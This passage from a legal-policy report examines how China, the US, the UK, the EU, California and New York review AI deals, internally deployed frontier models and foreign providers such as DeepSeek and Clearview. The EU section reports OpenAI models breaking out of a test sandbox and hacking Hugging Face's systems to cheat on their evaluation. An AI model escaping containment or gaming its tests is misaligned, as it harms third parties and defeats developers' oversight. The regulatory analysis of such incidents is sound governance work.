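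At least three legal theories would fit the order, each with different consequences for the next start-up. If the government acted because the founders still controlled a Beijing company, a start-up could escape review by properly closing or selling such a company. If it acted because technology was transferred without authorisation, a start-up could apply for a licence before moving. If Chinese origin is enough by itself, a start-up could do nothing to escape review, because it cannot change where its first engineers worked. The government has not said which theory it applied, and no court will clarify this because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law rules out any appeal.

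China's approach is partly reasonable, because reviewing foreign takeovers of domestic technology companies would achieve little if those companies could avoid review by changing their address a few months before the sale. US agencies apply similar logic when they disregard devices for avoiding a merger filing. But the US rule applies only to transactions structured to avoid a filing, while a test of origin could reach a company that moved for ordinary business reasons. France, for example, has little legal authority over Hugging Face's American parent, but it could claim jurisdiction over the whole company if French founders and a large research staff in Paris were a sufficient connection.

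### Undoing a completed deal

Meta had already integrated Manus when the order came. In early June, Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, early investors in Manus, including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, were planning to buy it back for $2 billion.

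In August, Manus told some users it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December and gave them until 23 August to copy it. Other users could continue without interruption, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced that it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

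The companies could return shares and delete data, but they could not restore Manus to its position in December 2025. Its annualised revenue had reportedly risen from $100 million to about $500 million by June, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would bring it closer to the Chinese authorities than before the sale. Meta's engineers also still have what they learned in five months of working with Manus.

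Meta, an American company, obeyed a Chinese order about Manus, a Singaporean one. The Chinese government has not published any threat, but it had leverage over both companies. Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from customers in China, mainly advertisers selling abroad. In March, newspapers reported that two Manus executives could not leave China. The *Wall Street Journal* described this as official advice, not a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. A country with less economic weight, or whose citizens at the company had all moved away, could adopt the same legal test and still fail to enforce it.

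### New rules for the next company that moves

On 1 June 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on outbound investment that took effect a month later. Reuters linked it to the Manus case, although neither the text nor the official explanation mentions Manus, and drafting had taken more than a year. Article 15 allows the government to review outbound investments that may affect national security, as well as later transfers of the foreign assets. *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Charltons, notes that the sale of an offshore subsidiary could therefore need review. The regulation covers individuals resident in China as well as companies.

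Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical personnel abroad, organising work there or giving remote guidance, and requires permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. It restricts staff moves only as a means of exporting controlled technology, so it is narrower than the ban on moving staff in sensitive sectors that some press reports described.

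This still addresses the movement of a team much more directly than anything in merger law. The CMA had to decide whether Inflection's employees and their know-how made up an enterprise, while a Chinese official needs only to ask whether the employees will take a listed technology with them. That question is also difficult, because engineers carry general skills as well as particular designs, and a broad reading of the rules would prevent many of them from working abroad at all.

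The penalties include forced sales of foreign assets and bans on outbound investment for one to three years. In October the planning agency also replaced its detailed 2017 rules. The new rules, in force since 1 December 2026, strengthen reporting of large overseas reinvestments, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026).

### Foreign investment review in the US and the UK

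The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review a foreign takeover of a US business of any size. A 2018 law extended its powers to some minority investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS has jurisdiction only if the buyer is foreign and the target has a business in the US, regardless of who invented the technology.

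ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017. Musical.ly had its headquarters in Shanghai but many American users. CFIUS later reviewed the deal, and in August 2020 the president ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. As in the Manus case, a government intervened in a completed deal between companies based elsewhere. But CFIUS based its jurisdiction on a business that was operating in the US at the time, whereas Manus had left China before the sale. ByteDance did not comply with the 2020 order. The joint venture in which it holds 19.9 percent was formed only after an act of Congress in 2024 and a Supreme Court ruling in 2025.

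CFIUS had no power over Meta's purchase of Manus because Meta is American. The separate US outbound investment programme, in force since January 2025, restricts American money going into Chinese AI. It gave Manus a reason to reduce its ties to China, and the move to Singapore then exposed it to the Chinese complaint.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has no turnover threshold and applies to British as well as foreign buyers. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25 percent of a company that carries out certain activities in the UK in any of 17 sectors, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. Artificial intelligence is one of those sectors, but the definition adopted in 2021 covers only companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. The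 developer of a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside it.

Ministers can also call in other deals that may threaten national security, for up to five years after completion. For these deals, a foreign company only has to supply goods or services to people in the UK to be covered. The power extends to purchases of assets, including technology licences. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, so the Act may also cover a non-exclusive licence like Groq's.

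| Regime | Connection required | Buyer | Meta's purchase of Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, security review | Direct or indirect investment in China | Foreign | Prohibited |
| China, technology export | Listed technology leaves China | Any recipient abroad | No public finding |
| US, CFIUS | A business in the US | Foreign | Not covered, as Meta is American |
| UK, mandatory notice | Listed activity in the UK | Any | Probably not covered |
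| UK, call-in | Activity in the UK, or supply to people there | Any | Possible if it threatened UK security |

### What a security review leaves unexamined

Investment screening avoids two problems that blocked merger control in the earlier cases. An authority can review a deal before the start-up earns money, and it can often look past the deal's form. But its nationality conditions leave large gaps. Microsoft and Inflection were both American, as were Nvidia and Groq, so CFIUS could not review either deal. China's foreign investment review would not have covered a purchase of Manus by a Chinese buyer with no foreign owners, even if that buyer had been Manus's closest competitor.

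Where screening does apply, it looks for security risks rather than harm to competition. A competition authority reviewing Meta's purchase would have asked how many companies offered comparable agents, whether Manus was likely to challenge Meta, and whether Meta could favour Manus on its own platforms. Nothing published about the Chinese review addresses these points. The order did preserve Manus as an independent company, which a competition authority might also have wanted. But the same office could clear a foreign purchase that harmed competition if it saw no security risk.

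A security review can prevent some misuse of a model, for example by keeping a foreign buyer away from its code or requiring the owner to store data domestically. It does not normally test whether the model is dangerous. Most Manus users kept the same agent throughout the dispute while its owner changed twice. These authorities would not review a developer that never sold shares to a foreigner, however capable its models were.

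The secrecy also does harm beyond the individual case. The CMA published enough about Inflection for lawyers to dispute its definition of an enterprise and for CADE to build on its work. CFIUS keeps its proceedings confidential, and the UK government publishes only brief summaries of its final orders, although companies can challenge both in court to some extent. Other founders can learn from China's single sentence that moving to Singapore may fail, but not what would have been enough. Their safest response may be to leave China before building anything valuable, which would harm the country more than the sale of one company.

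## Models used only inside the company that built them: the EU, California and New York

Anthropic and OpenAI each have models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes how many employees' doubts that the strongest models are safe to release have led to a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

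Researchers use the term internal deployment when a developer uses its own model without offering it to anyone else. This can be permanent or a stage before release. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). Safety researchers particularly worry that if a company uses its best model to design and train the next one, people may lose the ability to understand or control the result.

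When a company uses a model only internally, merger control and investment screening authorities have nothing to review unless someone buys a stake in the company. That leaves the AI laws of the EU, California and New York as possible grounds for review.

### What Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies that place a model or AI system on the EU market, and foreign companies whose system's output is used there. It also covers any provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and any deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) that is established or located in the EU.

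The EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or general-purpose model available on the EU market (European Union, 2024). "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. "Putting into service" is a separate term that includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that builds an AI system and gives it to its own staff in Paris may therefore well fall under the Act.

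Article 2 mentions putting into service only for AI systems, not for models. A model is the trained network, while a system, such as a coding agent that can edit files, combines a model with an interface, tools and permissions. Most of the Act's duties for systems concern a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, that does not include AI research.

The duties that would matter for a powerful unreleased model apply to providers of general-purpose models. Providers must document the model, and if it poses systemic risk they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. So the Act could cover a laboratory because of its in-house coding agent, yet the laboratory would have almost no duties unless the model inside the agent also counted as being on the market.

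### Recital 97 and the Commission's reading

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article. The law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes the wording of Recital 97, which contains four statements that are hard to reconcile:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
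- The duties for models do not apply if the provider uses its model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- General-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses before release only for research, development and prototyping.

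The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model is on the market once it is available in the EU through an API, download, cloud service or application. The Commission also treats a model that a company uses only in-house as on the market if the process it is used for is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation and are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

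On this reading, the Act does not cover a purely internal model. That is hard to reconcile with the word "always" in the recital's sentence on systemic risk. Taken literally, that sentence would deny the largest laboratories the exemption for internal processes, because the Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The laboratories could answer that a recital cannot extend Article 2, which covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market. This answer fits the article better, but it leaves very little purpose for the recital's sentence, which comes directly after the exemption.

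### Pistillo's wider reading

Pistillo argues for wider coverage from the recital's first statement. Staff can do little with a bare model, so a laboratory nearly always builds it into a system with access to code, computers and data. Once the laboratory gives that system to staff in the EU, it has put the system into service, and the model inside then counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite view, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but exclude those built on the most capable ones. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also argues that releasing a system internally can trigger the Act, and it too sees uncertainty about general-purpose models.

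The exemption for internal processes is the weak point in the argument that every model in an in-house system is on the market. If that were true, the exemption would cover hardly any internal use. Its drafters seem to have assumed that a company can use its own model without taking on a provider's duties. Pistillo considers the question open.

A simpler argument is that a business's in-house use of a model is a commercial activity, so giving the model to its own staff already places it on the market. Pistillo also examines this argument but has doubts, because "placing on the market" and "putting into service" would then mean almost the same thing.

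### The exemptions for research

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers experiments and at least part of the training. Pistillo reads it as ending when staff start using the finished system, even if the public never does.

Article 2(6) is potentially much broader. It exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory could claim that this covers a model it uses only for AI research. However, Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and the Act defines neither.

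Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. In that regulation, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Using a model to improve the company's training methods or run its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, and the Act would apply.

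The analogy has limits, some of which Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale. EU data protection law uses a broad concept of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a theoretical result about how models learn may become part of the next product. The word "solely" probably limits the exemption more, because a laboratory that also uses its unreleased model to fix bugs in a commercial chatbot has more than one purpose for it.

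### One unreleased model in two situations

A hypothetical laboratory in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and does not release it. Its engineers use the model as a coding agent to help build a successor. The legal position depends on where they work and where the results go:

| What the laboratory does | On the Commission's reading | On Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the US use the model, and the results stay there | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
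| Staff in Paris use the model | Outside, unless the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights | System and model covered |
| Staff in the US use the model and send the results to colleagues in Paris | Same as above | System covered through its output; model doubtful |
| The laboratory sells the results to a customer in Germany | Model probably covered | System covered; model arguable |

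In the third row, the laboratory put the system into service in the US, so it is hard to say that the model inside it is on the EU market. The Act covers the system because of its output, but this brings few duties, for the reason given above.

The successor complicates the first three rows. If the laboratory later sells the successor in Europe, the unreleased model has helped to make a product for third parties. Whether the Act applies to the unreleased model then depends on whether its help was essential. Under a strict test, its help would be essential only if the engineers could not have built the successor without it. A looser test would include any model that did a large part of the work, which would bring most internal coding agents at companies with European customers under the Act.

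The case is much clearer if the laboratory sells the model's results. Suppose it uses the model to design molecules and sells a list of promising ones to a drug company in Germany. Nobody outside the laboratory can use the model, but the laboratory would have nothing to sell without it, so the Commission would probably treat the model as placed on the EU market. The laboratory would then need a representative in the EU, technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the model's training data and the measures for systemic risk.

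It is less clear whether the Act applies when a company publishes a model's results for free. A mathematician in Paris can use a proof that an unreleased model produced in California, and the Act's definitions include things supplied free of charge. But a published proof is an unusual kind of service, and the case for the scientific research exemption would be strongest here.

### Duties before release and the power to designate

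If a company intends to sell a model in the EU, its duties start before release. According to the Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that it will pass that threshold. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks both during development and after release. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code lists a model's ability to automate AI research among the sources of such risk.

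The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, may also learn about an unreleased model from the file on a released one. For each model the code covers, a company must describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models.

But all these duties are written for models that will eventually reach the EU market. A company that has decided never to release a model, or has not decided yet, can argue that it has nothing to notify. A model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell could then receive the weakest supervision.

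The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the training used fewer than 10^25 operations. This helps with very capable models trained with little compute. It does not solve the problem of models used only inside the company that built them, because classifying a model does not place it on the market.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the package in June, aiming to keep the law's main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A summary by the research project ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*, lists later deadlines, simpler duties for smaller organisations and new restrictions on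 sexual deepfakes. None of these changes concerns internal use. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo considers the amendments more cosmetic than real, although her main complaint is that the Act regulates too much.

### What the Commission did after the Hugging Face intrusion

The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on a model that a developer offers only to chosen organisations or withholds from the EU. The Act's definitions set no minimum number of customers, so a developer that gives one European bank access to a model in the course of business has probably placed it on the EU market. A developer that blocks all European users has not placed its model on that market, although the Act may still apply to its AI system if a customer elsewhere uses the output in the EU.

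The closest documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face's production systems. The models did this to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan names OpenAI's flagship Sol as one of the two, while Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. The Commission's jurisdiction is easier to establish if a model already on sale in Europe took part.

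A few days later, on 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The evaluation unit had 36 people.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, and also about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions show that the Commission is concerned with events inside a laboratory, at least when the company already sells other models in the EU. But a request for information does not decide whether the Act covers an unreleased model, and neither company has publicly forced a decision by refusing to answer.

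Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament want the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, though removal would have no effect on a model that is not on the market. The groups also note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power. Verification matters most for internal models, because no outside user can test them and notice that they are stronger than their developers reported. Even a clear rule would have little effect on companies that deny the EU's jurisdiction, as DeepSeek and Clearview AI have done.

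### California and New York regulate the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly refers to internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law.

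The text of the law in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, meaning one above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. The definition doesn't mention customers, so a laboratory becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large enough training run. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same definitions.

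| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue | No minimum | Over $500m for the heavier duties | Over $500m for the heavier duties |
| Territorial link | EU market, use in the EU or output used there | No express clause | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
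| Model used only internally | Disputed | Covered for large developers | Covered for large developers |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m |
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In both states, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. It must also explain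 how the company reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

California and New York each require a large developer to send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the company may choose another reasonable schedule. In New York it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. Both states keep the summaries out of public records.

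The California and New York laws provide real oversight of models that are not for sale, which EU law does only on a disputed reading. But the oversight is light, because each company writes its own framework and neither law requires approval before a company uses a model internally. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least $15 million.

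The law also defines incidents narrowly. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could reasonably argue either way about whether what its models did qualifies as an incident.

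### The territorial link and the federal challenge

The final text of the RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in the state, but the clause is wider. A Californian laboratory that never releases a model would still be covered if it ran the model in a New York data centre, and probably if its engineers in Manhattan used it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also name their main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs.

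SB 53 has no such clause. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the New York clause may help the state against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much a state may burden trade with other states. In practice, California needs such a clause less because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco. SB 53 would be weakest against a developer with no presence in the state.

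The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI, and just over a week later Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both laws could conflict with such federal efforts. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need Congress to override the laws or a court to strike them down.

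Both laws let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. This applies only to incident reports, so companies would still have to submit quarterly summaries on internal use unless Congress or a court removed that requirement.

### A laboratory worth billions with almost no sales

The version of New York's law that Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

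The change greatly affects laboratories that raise money from investors and sell little. Investors value one hypothetical New York laboratory at $30 billion. It has spent $400 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its revenue last year was $20 million. Under the original test, it would have been a large developer, because its spending was four times the threshold. Under the final test, it needs no safety framework, quarterly summaries or disclosure statement unless its revenue grows 25-fold.

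A frontier developer that does not count as large must still report critical incidents, and it may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But it has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties. New York's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one would not be fined under that clause even if it failed to report an incident.

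The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties, so if the laboratory offered its model to European customers, it would have the same duties as OpenAI. It could be fined up to €15 million, because the Act sets the maximum at 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 3 percent of its turnover is only $600,000. If it kept the model in-house and outside Europe, the EU duties would not apply either. The laboratory in this example would then have no duty in any of the three jurisdictions to assess the model's dangers, even though the model is above every compute threshold.

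The laboratory could become a large developer without any change to the model. If its revenue grew past $500 million, it would become one only in the following calendar year. A takeover could also change its status, because the revenue of a company that controls the laboratory counts as well. The revenue of a partner that finances the laboratory without gaining control does not count, so the kind of partnership that fell outside merger law can also leave a laboratory below the threshold in AI law.

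Lawmakers had reasons to prefer a revenue test, since California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and revenue is easier to check than spending on computing power. But the hypothetical laboratory is neither small nor behind the frontier, and a company that can pay $400 million for one training run can afford a risk assessment. A test that covered companies with more than either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in training costs would include the laboratory and still exempt ordinary start-ups.

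SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers developers with ample resources. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. It can only make recommendations, and changing the threshold would take a new law.

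## DeepSeek and Clearview AI: providers with no office in the country

California can enforce its AI law partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. European authorities have found it harder to enforce data protection law against DeepSeek and Clearview AI, which have no office in Europe. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot and publishes its models for anyone to download. Clearview AI, based in New York, lets police forces search a database of billions of faces that it copied from the internet. Both companies told European authorities that European data law did not apply to them.

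### When EU data law applies to a company abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 3, a company falls under the regulation if it meets any one of three tests:

- It has an establishment in the EU and uses the data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if its computers are elsewhere.
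- It has no establishment in the EU but offers goods or services to people there, whether or not they pay.
- It has no establishment in the EU but monitors how people behave there.

An establishment can be small and need not handle the data itself. Google ran its search engine from California, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that European data law covered the search engine because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that funded it.

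The second test depends on whether the company intends to serve people in the EU. According to the GDPR's preamble, evidence of this includes a website that takes orders in a European language or currency the company would not use at home, but a website that Europeans can open is not enough on its own. Monitoring includes tracking people online and building profiles of them.

None of the data law tests sets a minimum number of users. Inflection's chatbot had too few users in Germany for German merger control to apply, but data law can apply to a company with only a few users in a country if it meant to reach them.

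A company with no establishment in the EU that falls under the GDPR because it offers services to people there or monitors them must normally appoint a representative in the EU, a person or firm that authorities and users can contact. The data protection authority of every member state can act against the company, whereas a company with its European headquarters in Dublin answers mainly to the Irish authority.

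### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, when the company's chatbot topped the American app charts. The Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

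The authority checked, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order it issued a day later, records that the app had gone from the stores but that the website and existing accounts still worked. The authority concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, so the second test applied. It found several violations, including a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of an EU representative, and prohibited DeepSeek, with immediate effect, from processing the data of people in Italy.

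The order has only one sentence on the hardest legal question, whether DeepSeek had aimed its service at Italy or Italians had simply found it. Apple's and Google's Italian app stores had listed DeepSeek's app since mid-January. Developers choose the countries where their apps are listed, so the listing is better evidence of an intention to serve Italians than a website that anybody can open. DeepSeek had some grounds to argue otherwise. According to a later decision by AGCM (2025), Italy's competition and consumer authority, it has no office outside China, bought no advertising in Italy, and published its terms of use only in English.

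### Berlin's notice to the app stores

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gave fuller reasons for applying the GDPR. Google's and Apple's stores described the app in German, and people could use it in German. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove the app from the German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China.

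On 27 June Kamp notified the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google that DeepSeek's app was illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone send an online platform such a notice, and the platform must then decide promptly whether to remove the content. Both companies refused to block the app. Kamp's annual report as Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announced a complaint through the platforms' internal procedure and, if that failed, possibly an out-of-court dispute settlement.

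Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether platforms should judge complicated data protection disputes, and points out that a non-binding notice might make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains lawful in another.

Kamp's legal argument, which relied on the GDPR's rules for transferring data outside the EU, was also open to dispute. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that these rules do not cover data that users send directly to a company abroad, and cites guidelines by the EU's data protection board. On this view, the GDPR still binds DeepSeek, but the authority should rely on other duties, such as security and transparency. Kamp also mentioned data that DeepSeek passes on to other Chinese companies, and her argument is stronger there.

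### South Korea's different result

Authorities in at least a dozen other European countries opened inquiries, asked questions or received complaints, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). Some, such as Lithuania's, warned users not to enter sensitive data. Greece's authority opened an investigation in February 2025, which had one formal result. Under pressure from the authority, DeepSeek appointed a Vienna firm called Prighter as its representative in late May, Pulse-Z's *Too much data, too little protection* reports.

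South Korea got much more from DeepSeek, which admitted shortcomings to the country's Personal Information Protection Commission and appointed legal representatives there in February 2025. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app, let users keep their conversations out of model training, and stopped sending data to Beijing Volcano Engine, another Chinese company. Downloads resumed within ten weeks.

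DeepSeek had no office in South Korea or Italy when the inquiries began. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference in its response partly to the Korean regulator's reputation, since it had ordered other companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully collected data, and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. The two authorities also made different demands. The Korean commission let the service return while DeepSeek continued to store data in China. Italy's Garante had treated storage in China as a violation in itself, so DeepSeek could satisfy it only by changing how the whole service worked.

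### What changed for users

Italians could no longer download the app from the stores, but the website and the copies already on their phones still worked. The Garante asked a group of internet providers for help. They did not block the site, because Italian law lets authorities order blocks for pirated football and illegal betting but not for data protection violations, according to Longo in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

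The Italian order was still in force in January 2026. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its annual report published in July 2026, lists the order but no fine or other later action against DeepSeek.

Another Italian authority, the AGCM, has obtained concessions from DeepSeek. In April 2025 it opened a consumer protection case because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek attended a hearing and offered permanent warnings in Italian, a full Italian translation of its terms, and technical work to reduce errors. The AGCM accepted these commitments and closed the case without finding an infringement. The Italian terms were to be the first national version of the service.

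DeepSeek's two Italian cases are hard to reconcile. If DeepSeek obeyed the Garante, it would have no Italian users to warn, but its commitments to the AGCM require it to recognise visitors from Italy and show them Italian terms. Those commitments will make it harder for DeepSeek to say again that it doesn't offer its service in Italy.

Users elsewhere in the EU got somewhat clearer terms. When the Garante acted, DeepSeek's privacy policy already disclosed that the company stored data in China. Since February 2025 the policy has had a section for European users, and it now gives them a right to opt out of model training. Christakis doubts that authorities can check whether DeepSeek honours such requests.

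DeepSeek's worldwide downloads grew by 960 percent in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. The platform had a large share of users in China, Belarus, Cuba and Russia, but a small share in Western countries. Christakis and Raj attribute the small Western share to regulators. Their claim is hard to verify because the app stayed in the German stores and Western users had well-known alternatives. An order about DeepSeek's chatbot doesn't affect people who run the model on their own computers, because they send DeepSeek no data.

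In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools, including products that others had built with them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies*. A government can stop using a foreign company's products without having jurisdiction over the company, but the ban does not protect private users.

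### Clearview: a database of Europeans for police elsewhere

Clearview's software collects photographs of faces from websites and social media. A client uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the system returns matching photographs with links to where they appeared. Most people in the database don't know they are in it. The company has no office in the UK or the EU and offers these people no service, so European authorities had to rely mainly on the monitoring test.

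In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. The ICO regarded the company as monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK as well as identifying them, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The UK had kept the GDPR's three tests after leaving the EU, but applied them to the UK instead of the EU.

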